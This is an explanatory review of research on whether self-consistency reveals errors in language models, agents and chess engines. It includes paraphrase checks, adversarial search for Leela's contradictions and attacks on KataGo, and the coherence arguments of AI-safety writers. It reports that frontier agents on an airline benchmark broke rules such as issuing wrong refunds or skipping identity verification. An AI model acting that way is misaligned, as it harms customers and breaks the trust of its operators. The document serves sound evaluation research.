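If a model gives different answers to an exam question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. This isn't true of questions about values or goals. Hägele and colleagues show Sonnet 4 switching, in almost every sample, between two answers to a question about being disconnected. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data. The switching might reflect unstable goals, an unclear question, or the lack of a preference.

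Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a sensible agent should not be indifferent. They collected 20 answers to each question from each model, then used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort them into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question. They gave only one position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

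Versions of GPT-4.1 with additional training on narrow sets of examples contradicted themselves much more than the original. The original described itself the same way each time the researchers asked who it was, while a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions in 20 answers. Part of the difference may reflect damage to general ability, since the two least consistent versions also lost 16 and 20 points on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

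Graham and colleagues designed their test to count only obvious contradictions, and they do not claim that leading models are coherent in general. They also asked clear questions, unlike the hard ones on which Hägele and colleagues found the most random errors. The two sets of results are compatible because a model can describe itself the same way every time and still give different answers to a difficult physics question.

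Random errors can also have different causes. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, distinguishes between losing track of information in a long task, failing to look for information, and having poorly calibrated values. It predicts that the first causes most of the variance. To test this, it proposes repeating the important information just before a model acts and seeing whether the failure disappears. The post reports no results from this test.

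### Errors that repetition can reveal

Someone without an answer key can use a model's repeated answers to calculate a minimum error rate. If a question has one right answer, at most one of the different answers to it is correct, so accuracy cannot be higher than consistency. A model with 85% consistency must be wrong at least 15% of the time. If its accuracy is 80%, this minimum accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 75%, which is also the error-incoherence that the approximate formula gives.

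High error-incoherence therefore helps someone checking a model, because most of the error shows up as inconsistency. The Qwen3 results suggest that repeating an easy question becomes relatively less informative as models grow, unless faulty answer keys explain the trend. Larger models make fewer errors on these questions, but a larger share of those errors are the same every time. Even on hard questions, many errors can be systematic. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of its GPQA cases for every student who ran them.

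Whether an error counts as systematic also depends on what the researchers vary. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems whose numbers could be changed and found that particular numbers repeatedly caused mistakes. For example, a small Qwen model converted units without justification whenever one problem mentioned exactly one cup of water. Repeating the same problem would produce the same mistake, but changing the number of cups could expose it. A consistency check that changes the input in a known way can therefore find errors that repetition misses.

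One can also compare a model's answers with another model's, but the two models may share systematic errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both models were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often. Models from the same company also agreed on wrong answers slightly more often than models from different companies.

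## Whether consistency shows which answers are correct

How much a consistency check raises the chance that a particular answer is right depends on how often the model's wrong answers also pass. If most of the model's errors are systematic, many wrong answers will pass, so passing is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

### The value of a passed check

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and 90% of the right answers pass a check, such as whether the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded. If 40% of the wrong answers also pass, then out of 100 answers, 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes has a 54/70, or 77%, chance of being right. If 80% of the wrong answers pass, that chance falls to 54/86, or 63%.

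This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once one has seen its effect. If a is the model's accuracy, r the share of right answers that pass and w the share of wrong answers that pass, the general formula is:

P(right, given a pass) = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × w)

The table keeps accuracy at 60% and r at 90%.

| Wrong answers that pass | Right after a pass | Right after a failure |
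|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 20% |
| 80% | 63% | 43% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so passing the check doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. Gemma 2 came close to this in Hariprasad's medical study, where it kept its wrong answers across prompt styles about as often as its right ones.

The ratio r/w measures how strongly a pass indicates that an answer is right. It can fall as models grow, even if larger models repeat their right answers more often. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the ratio was about 1.5 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 1.2 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

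The probability that a passing answer is right also depends on the model's accuracy. If only 20% of a model's answers are right, a pass in the first row of the table raises that probability to just 36%, so most answers that pass are still wrong.

The same reasoning applies when two judges agree. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had language models play 31 characters, such as a literary critic or a taxi driver, and decide which of two stories was more like a third. The characters with a professional approach to texts were right 71.0% of the time on average. When two of them agreed, they were right 78% of the time. That figure would be 86% if their errors were independent, but both were wrong on 16.4% of the comparisons, about twice as often as independence implies.

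Many studies give each answer a consistency score instead of a pass or fail. They usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. For a pass-or-fail check, the AUROC is (1 + r − w)/2, which gives 0.75 and 0.55 for the first two rows of the table. The AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the most consistent answers are usually right.

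### Rewording the question

*Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether consistency across paraphrases predicts accuracy. The researchers wrote 3 to 10 paraphrase templates for each of 16 categories of factual question, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, and applied them to more than 14,000 questions. Five language models answered every wording with no randomness. The consistency score was the average similarity in meaning between a model's answers to different wordings of the same question.

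The researchers also had each model answer the original question ten times with some randomness. They trained a simple statistical model to predict from these scores whether an answer was right. The table shows how often these predictions were correct for Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model from Google. The last column leaves out categories in which Flan-UL2 was right at most 10% of the time.

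| Basis for the prediction | All categories | Without the hardest categories |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict "wrong" | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Consistency across paraphrases | 88.6% | 75.3% |
| Consistency across repeated samples | 89.2% | 76.9% |
| Both | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| Both, plus category and popularity of the subject | 91.5% | 82.9% |

Consistency across repeated samples predicted which answers were correct slightly better than consistency across paraphrases, and using both worked better than either alone. Paraphrases therefore provide some information that repeated sampling does not, though here that information improved the predictions by only about one percentage point.

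Tests on more recent models gave a similar result. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared four ways of judging an answer, using 16 models and six benchmarks. The first two were repeated sampling and paraphrasing the question. The third added an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and measured how much the model's answers shifted. In the fourth, the model stated its own confidence. The table gives the average AUROC.

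| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | Paraphrases | Added sentence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 | 0.542 |
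| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.496 |

Paraphrases did slightly worse than repeated sampling on all six benchmarks, possibly because some paraphrases change the meaning of the question, which makes right answers fail the check. Adding a sentence, which leaves the original question intact, had the highest AUROC on every benchmark, although its lead over repeated sampling was sometimes as small as 0.015.

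The type of question mattered more than the choice of consistency check. All three checks worked worst on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, probably because a model with only a few options can more easily pick the same wrong one twice.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that most of the answers accepted for their consistency are right. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the models answered only about 15% of questions correctly. This estimate comes from the scores for stated confidence, which ranked answers no better than chance. Wu and colleagues also calculated the share of right answers among those a user would accept at various levels of consistency. For the added-sentence method, this share averaged 94% on SVAMP but only 39% on SimpleQA, so most of the accepted answers on SimpleQA would be wrong.

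Translation changes a question's form more than paraphrasing does. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) asked GPT-3.5 questions in English. The model then paraphrased the questions or translated them into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, and answered its own versions. Some questions asked for simple facts, such as who won an Olympic medal, and others came from four benchmarks of language understanding. As a baseline, they also asked the English questions twice in the same words.

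GPT-3.5 was always more consistent on questions it had answered correctly in English than on those it had answered incorrectly. The gap was wider across paraphrases and translations than between the two identical English runs, so rewording or translating a question separated right answers from wrong ones better than repeating it did. This differs from the results of Rabinovich and Wu, perhaps because GPT-3.5 ran at a low temperature and so its answers varied little when the question stayed the same. On questions about downhill skiing medals, for example, it gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when the English question was repeated verbatim but 61.5% of the time when it was paraphrased.

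Ohmer and colleagues regard this pattern as a weakness, because a model that is consistent mainly when it is right may have learned each fact separately in each language. But the pattern helps people check answers, because asking the same question in another language can expose errors that change with the language.

In the same study, GPT-3.5 was generally more accurate on questions about a country's writers and companies when the question was in that country's language. The language of the question is therefore a clue to which of two conflicting answers to trust. In Dutch, the model's accuracy on the birth years of Dutch writers was almost 4 points above its average across languages. That advantage is too small to settle most conflicts.

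### Logically related questions

A model may reliably repeat an isolated fact even if it has learned little else about the subject. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but it changed its answer when other speakers in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis.

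The researchers wanted to know whether they could use related questions to identify the answers a model would keep under such pressure. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected about eight related ones, including prerequisites, logical implications and facts on the same theme. Their score is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, multiplied by the geometric mean of the corresponding shares for the related questions. If a model always gets the main question right and gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

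Among answers that were right every time, those with high scores were more likely to stay right after misleading input. With one misleading contribution from simulated peers in the prompt, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the highest-scoring 35% of questions and by 28.8 points on the lowest-scoring 35%. The other three models in the study showed similar differences.

Every answer in this comparison was right to begin with, so the experiment tests whether right answers are stable. It doesn't show that the score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Computing the score also requires an answer key for the related questions, though it could still help if those questions are easier to check than the main one.

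Sub-questions about images have the same limitation, but they can be used to estimate how often the main answer is right when the sub-answer is right or wrong. Pythia, the vision-language model that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, answered the main question correctly in 74% of pairs where the sub-answer was right and 61% of pairs where the sub-answer was wrong. Its overall accuracy on main questions was 70%, so a correct sub-answer was only slight evidence that the main answer was right.

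A model's written reasoning can be compared with its final answer without an answer key. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, the model rewarded only for correct final answers was right about 59% of the time when its answer matched its reasoning and 33% of the time when it did not. A mismatch was therefore a useful warning, but a match raised the probability of a correct answer to only about 5 points above the model's average of 53.6%.

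### Agents that take different routes

When a model works as an agent, researchers can compare its actions as well as its answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different passages. The agents could search for documents by title, read a document or submit an answer. Each model attempted every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total.

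Mehta called a question consistent for a model if its ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they contained four or more. Two agents can read the same documents in a different order and both be right, so varied actions don't prove an error. They may still reflect uncertainty in the model about how to proceed.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on consistent questions | Accuracy on inconsistent questions | AUROC |
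|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

The AUROC measures how well inconsistency predicted that a model's most common answer was wrong. Mehta reports the best of several measures of inconsistency for each model, which probably makes the figures slightly too high. The best measure was the number of different action sequences for Gemini 3 Pro, and how varied the final answers were for the other models. Comparing runs after only two steps predicted wrong answers little better than chance (0.49 to 0.60), so a user would have to let the runs continue.

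Consistency was the weakest signal of correctness for the most accurate model and the strongest for the least accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted consistently on 61% of the questions it got wrong by majority vote, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the order fits the idea that a better model's remaining errors can be harder to detect by running it repeatedly on the same question.

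For three of the four models, agreement between runs was still useful for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. When Llama, Claude and GPT-5 answered only if three runs agreed, their accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points, to between 87% and 88%, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Taking a majority vote of three runs on every question raised accuracy by at most 2 points.

Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point from requiring three runs to agree, although it had the highest AUROC in the table. Its different routes often seem to have led to the same wrong answer, so the number of routes was a better sign of error than disagreement among answers. Mehta also had the other three models rate their own confidence. As in the study by Wu and colleagues, these ratings were nearly useless, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55.

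### Difficulty as a confounder

Models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent on easy questions. Difficulty can therefore act as a confounder, a factor that produces a correlation between two things by influencing both. In this invented example, one model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

| Questions | Pass the check | Right among them | Fail the check | Right among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
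| Easy | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Hard | 30 | 9 (30%) | 70 | 21 (30%) |
| All | 110 | 81 (74%) | 90 | 39 (43%) |

Across all 200 questions, a pass raises the probability of a right answer from 60% to 74%. Within the easy group and within the hard group, a pass doesn't change the probability, because the check only separates easy questions from hard ones. That is still useful to someone who can't tell which questions are hard. But if all the questions are hard, as they may be when people most need help with checking, a pass doesn't make an answer any more likely to be right.

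Mehta tested for this by grouping the questions according to the four models' average accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones.

| Questions | Llama | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | +17.6 | +32.8 | +26.1 | +45.3 |
| Easy (132) | +11.2 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +16.5 |
| Medium (32) | +6.7 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +34.3 |
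| Hard (36) | −5.6 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| Hard, with more lenient grading | +8.9 | +16.1 | +9.7 | +11.5 |

Every gap within a group is smaller than the model's gap across all questions, usually much smaller, so difficulty accounts for much of the overall relationship. When Mehta controlled for difficulty as a continuous variable, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a lack of variation, since Claude was both consistent and right on 68% of the questions.

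These corrections may be too strong. The difficulty measure includes the tested model's own accuracy, so a question counts as harder partly because that model got it wrong. Controlling for difficulty then removes some of the relationship the test is supposed to detect. Estimating difficulty from other models would avoid this problem.

Grading also affects the results on the hard questions. A model was consistent on a hard question in 61 cases, and the grading program marked its most common answer wrong in 52 of them. The program used fuzzy matching, which accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. It therefore rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul".

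In Mehta's analysis, a single annotator judged that about 30% of the 52 answers were actually right. That leaves roughly 36 wrong answers out of 61, or about 60%. Under the more lenient grading, which accepts answers that share enough words with the reference, consistent answers were more accurate than inconsistent ones for all four models. Some questions probably counted as hard only because the program kept rejecting right answers to them. Even so, a consistent answer to a hard question was more likely to be wrong than right.

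On hard questions, at least one of the ten runs was right in 27 of the 69 inconsistent cases, so a person who investigated the disagreement could sometimes have found the right answer.

A consistency score that indicates a reliable answer for one type of question may also mean little for another. In the study by Rabinovich and colleagues, models' answers about people's religions were often wrong but still consistent, perhaps because there are few religions to choose from. Questions about sports and colors also have few plausible answers, but the models were relatively accurate on those.

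Comparing questions within a category removes much of this effect. For Flan-UL2, a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency across paraphrases multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 for questions about capitals and 1.8 for questions about sports. (The paper reports these figures as coefficients, but its significance tests make sense only if they are odds ratios.) The calculation controlled for the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page visits, and for consistency across repeated samples. Consistency across paraphrases therefore helped predict right answers among questions of the same type about equally well-known subjects, at least in these two categories, which were among the model's best.

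## Strong systems that still contradict themselves

Chess engines play far better than any human, but even a beginner can catch some of their mistakes. Nobody can say exactly how good most chess positions are, yet the rules of the game guarantee that certain pairs of positions are equally good. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used such pairs to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). They ran four checks:

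- **Mirrored positions.** White receives Black's arrangement of pieces and Black receives White's. A player in the same situation should have the same chances.
- **Rotated boards.** Turning or reflecting the board changes nothing if it has no pawns, which move in only one direction, and neither player can castle.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning.
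- **Recommended moves.** Leela's rating already assumes good play, so playing the move it recommends should leave the rating about the same.

For the rotated boards, the researchers generated 200,000 random positions with four pieces on each side. They compared each with its seven rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference in rating. Each of the other checks used 400,000 positions from the middle of master-level games. The table gives the share of positions on which Leela's ratings differed by more than a given amount.

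| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated boards | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

Differences above 0.1 were almost 90 times as common on rotated boards as on mirrored positions, partly because each rotated board had seven chances to fail. If those chances were independent, a failure rate of 0.9% for each would produce the observed 6.1%, but 0.9% is still about 13 times the rate for mirrored positions. Random boards without pawns are also rare in real games, so Leela's training probably included few of them.

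Some of the small differences after recommended moves are not errors. The result of a game becomes less uncertain as the end approaches, so even an ideal rating would shift slightly with each move. Fluri and colleagues estimate this shift at roughly 1/N, where N is the number of moves left, counting both players' moves. With 20 moves left, the shift would be about 0.05.

The larger differences include blunders. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. That move gave White an opportunity for checkmate. After the move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%.

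Leela examined only 400 positions, or nodes, before each rating. Its first search probably missed the danger because it had to divide those nodes among all of Black's possible moves. The second search started with the rook already on e8, which left more nodes for White's replies. The contradiction shows that moving the rook to e8 did not preserve the 68% chances. It doesn't show that 68% was too high, since Black may have had a better move.

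### How much more search helps

Leela's ratings become more consistent when it examines more nodes, though Fluri and colleagues tested this only for recommended moves. With a single node, which means no search, 11.2% of ratings changed by more than 0.25, compared with 0.5% at 100 nodes.

Further improvement was slower. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure. On a graph with logarithmic scales, failures fell in nearly a straight line as search increased, which is the sign of a power law:

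failure rate ∝ (number of nodes)^(−α)

The exponent α is the logarithm of the reduction in failures divided by the logarithm of the increase in search. For a threefold reduction from eight times as much search, α = ln 3 / ln 8 = 0.53. If the same law continued to hold, a thousandfold reduction would take 1,000^(1/α) times as much search, as shown in the last column of the table.

| Difference in rating | Failures, 400 nodes | Failures, 3,200 nodes | α | Extra search for 1,000 times fewer failures |
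|---|---|---|---|---|
| > 0.05 | 19.5% | 6.5% | 0.53 | about 500,000 times |
| > 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.79 | about 6,000 times |
| > 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.91 | about 2,000 times |

The last column is only an illustration, because it would take Leela from 400 nodes to between 800,000 and 200 million, far outside the range the researchers tested. The exponents are also uncertain. For differences above 0.25, the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.1 because the published percentages are rounded. For differences above 0.05, the exponent was only about 0.35 between 100 and 400 nodes, so it isn't constant.

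Search also seems to matter for Stockfish, another superhuman engine. It can rate positions with either a neural network or an older formula that human experts designed. Fluri and colleagues adjusted the amount of search until each version was about as strong as Leela, which took 81,000 nodes with the network and 4.1 million with the formula. At this similar strength, the formula version contradicted itself about half as often. After recommended moves, its ratings changed by more than 0.1 in 8.5% of positions, compared with 15.8% for the network version. On rotated boards, the figures were 2.5% and 5.6%.

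When the researchers cut the formula version to 81,000 nodes as well, it became much weaker than the network version, and its failures rose to 13.5% after recommended moves and 19.2% on rotated boards. They take this as slight evidence that its larger search, not the formula, had made it more consistent. These percentages can't be compared with Leela's, because Stockfish is quicker to treat a position as completely won or lost.

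### Why contradictions cost so few games

A chess engine's strength is its average result over whole games, so rare errors barely affect it. At 400 nodes, Leela's evaluation of the position changed by more than 0.5 after 0.03% of its recommended moves. If Leela makes 40 moves in a game and each independently carries that risk, such a change occurs in about 1.2% of games. Even if every one of those changes turned a win into a loss, Leela's average score against an equal opponent would fall only from 50% to 48.8%. Its Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, would drop by about 8 points, a difference that takes thousands of games to detect.

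The harm to an engine's play is probably smaller, because a wrong rating doesn't always lead to a wrong move. To choose a move, an engine only has to rank the best one first. If Leela overrates every option in a position by 0.5, it fails the consistency check but still plays the best move.

Engines also search again at every turn, so a mistaken rating of a position ten moves away matters little if the engine corrects it before the game gets there. With the rook move to e8, the correction came too late, because Leela found the problem only after the move that caused it. Even then, the opponent has to see the checkmate to benefit.

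### When someone looks for the failures

All these estimates assume that games reach bad positions by chance. Someone who looks for contradictions can find them much faster. Fluri and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards, kept those on which Leela's rating changed most when the board was turned upside down, then combined and altered them to make new ones, repeating the process over many rounds.

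The researchers gave Leela 1,600 nodes and compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm, examining 50,000 boards with each. Random sampling found differences above 0.75 on about five boards (0.01%). The genetic algorithm found them on about 40 to 100 boards (0.08% to 0.2%) in each of three runs. It found fewer small differences than random sampling because it concentrated on boards that produced large ones.

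Typical inconsistency is how often a system contradicts itself on ordinary inputs. Worst-case inconsistency is the largest contradiction that any input can produce. A search can only show that it is at least as large as the largest contradiction found. Leela's typical inconsistency is low, but one run of the genetic algorithm found a board on which its ratings differed by more than 1, the gap between a certain win and a draw.

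Research on Go shows that an opponent can beat a strong system by exploiting a rare weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go engine. They won by leading KataGo into situations it misjudged, though they were not strong players in general. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

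A later study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), examined Go programs with defenses against such attacks. Three of the defended programs were superhuman in ordinary games. A fourth, which used a different kind of neural network, played as well as top humans and became superhuman with more search. The researchers measured vulnerability to attack separately from playing strength, because a program's results in ordinary games don't show how it will do against an opponent trained to beat it.

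The gap between typical and worst-case inconsistency also appears in language models. Fluri and colleagues tested a small model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. When they paraphrased one randomly chosen fact in each case, the prediction changed only if the model had been close to undecided. When they paraphrased the fact that most influenced the model, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", but only 7% of its "violation" predictions changed to "no violation".

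### Frontier agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

No general-purpose language model is as far ahead of people as Leela is at chess, and language models contradict themselves far more often, as o1-mini's forecasts and many models' answers to paraphrased questions show. The most direct recent evidence about strong models comes from agents that attempt the same task several times. In the 2026 study of 15 models by Rabanser and colleagues, the measure of this is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is:

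outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An 80% success rate gives 0.36. The researchers average the scores over all tasks.

One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and combine several steps. The table uses results from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The names of the Google models come from Princeton's *Provider* page, and the name of GPT-5.5 comes from its *Agent* page. The last column shows the lowest possible outcome consistency at each accuracy, which an agent would get if it had the same success rate on every question.

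| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Least accurate of the 15 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 |

GPT-5.5 was more accurate than both older Gemini models but less consistent. For any one question, two of its attempts had about a 25% to 30% chance of ending differently, one in success and the other in failure. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the chance was 10% to 12%. (The ranges allow for three to five attempts per question.)

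The least accurate agent was as consistent as the most accurate one, because repeated failure counts as consistency. Across all 15 agents, accuracy and outcome consistency had a correlation of about 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.71, so the data can't rule out either a fairly strong relationship or none. Without the least accurate agent, the correlation is 0.51.

The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, in which agents change bookings, cancel flights and issue refunds. The researchers used only the 26 tasks in which other researchers had not found errors. Three Princeton University pages report results for individual agents: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

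The scores on those pages fit three attempts per task, not the five that Rabanser and colleagues describe. With three attempts, a task with mixed results always scores 1/9. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 then means 21 tasks had the same result every time and five had mixed results, since (21 + 5/9) / 26 = 0.829. Combining these counts with accuracy gives the last three columns of the table.

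| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks always completed | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

GPT-5.5 was almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku, an early-2024 model, but the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. Nearly all the progress came from tasks that the older model always failed and the newer one always completed. With so few tasks, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

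Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* concludes from this that scaling alone will not make agents reliable. The explanation for the larger models' variation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly, and some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks repeatedly.

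The settings may also put newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so those ran on their developers' default settings. Some of the variation in reasoning models may come from randomness that the researchers removed from other models. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models generally scored higher than others on overall reliability, which covers more than consistency between runs.

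An agent's own confidence is not a reliable substitute for repeated runs. On GAIA, the confidence ratings of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent, separated its successes from its failures with an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.5.

### Failures too rare for a benchmark to find

When an agent can spend money or delete data, its worst run may matter more than its average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average.

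On τ-bench, a language model checked each run for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity. The newest models had the lowest violation rates. The published scores imply violations in 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 runs, but only four of GPT-5.2's and five of GPT-5.5's.

Those few violations were not all minor. The researchers weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6 and GPT-5.2's averaged 0.625, so each model had at least one violation with the highest weight. The ratings could be wrong, since they came from an older model, GPT-4o, but they show how an agent can break rules less often and still commit serious violations.

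Small benchmarks also can't rule out rare failures. If a system passes n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. An agent that passed all 78 runs on τ-bench could still fail almost 4% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 78 runs cover only 26 different tasks. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, researchers would need about 30,000 runs without one.

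Chess engines are fast enough for tests of that size. Leela's ratings never differed by more than 0.75 on the 400,000 mirrored positions, so larger differences probably occur in fewer than one in 130,000 positions drawn at random from master games. That limit doesn't apply to positions an opponent chooses.

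## The argument that capability forces coherent beliefs

Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any human but still contradicts itself, so a system can be very capable without being fully consistent. Many writers on AI safety still expect sufficiently advanced systems to become coherent, because incoherence is wasteful. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions, which give every outcome a numerical value, and to act approximately like rational economic agents. He expected this of any design unless its designers counteracted it. The hot mess theory instead predicts that systems become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

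Most of this literature is about preferences, not beliefs. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions has incoherent preferences. An example of incoherent beliefs is giving a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. A person can have either problem without the other. For example, someone with those beliefs about the coin may still rank pizza toppings consistently.

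Applied to beliefs, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Incoherent beliefs cause losses that coherent beliefs would avoid.
2. Training or competition removes avoidable losses.
3. Sufficiently capable systems will therefore have coherent beliefs.

### Sure losses and needless errors

The traditional support for the first premise is the Dutch book argument, which shows that a trader can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who bets according to incoherent probabilities. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies it to conditional probability. Suppose someone gives event A a 60% chance, B a 70% chance if A happens, and both together a 20% chance. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%.

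This person will buy or sell three kinds of ticket at prices that match those probabilities. Each ticket pays $1 if it wins. The ticket on "B if A happens" is refunded if A does not happen. A trader sells the person ten tickets on A and ten on "B if A happens", then buys from the person ten tickets on A and B both happening.

| Outcome | Trader's result on A | On "B if A happens" | On both | Total |
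|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does not happen | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| A happens, B does not | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Both happen | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

If the third price had been 42 cents, no combination of these tickets would have guaranteed a profit.

The philosopher James Joyce (1998) argued, without appealing to betting, that incoherent beliefs are needlessly inaccurate because some coherent set of beliefs is closer to the truth whatever happens. A plot shows this for the Brier score, with the probability of an event on one axis and the probability of its opposite on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. Moving any other forecast to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both outcomes.

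For example, if a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, moving to 55% and 45% lowers the Brier score by 0.0025 whether or not the event happens.

This is the better argument for the first premise, because the loss doesn't depend on an opponent. But it doesn't show that coherent forecasters are more accurate than incoherent ones, since a coherent forecast can still be badly wrong.

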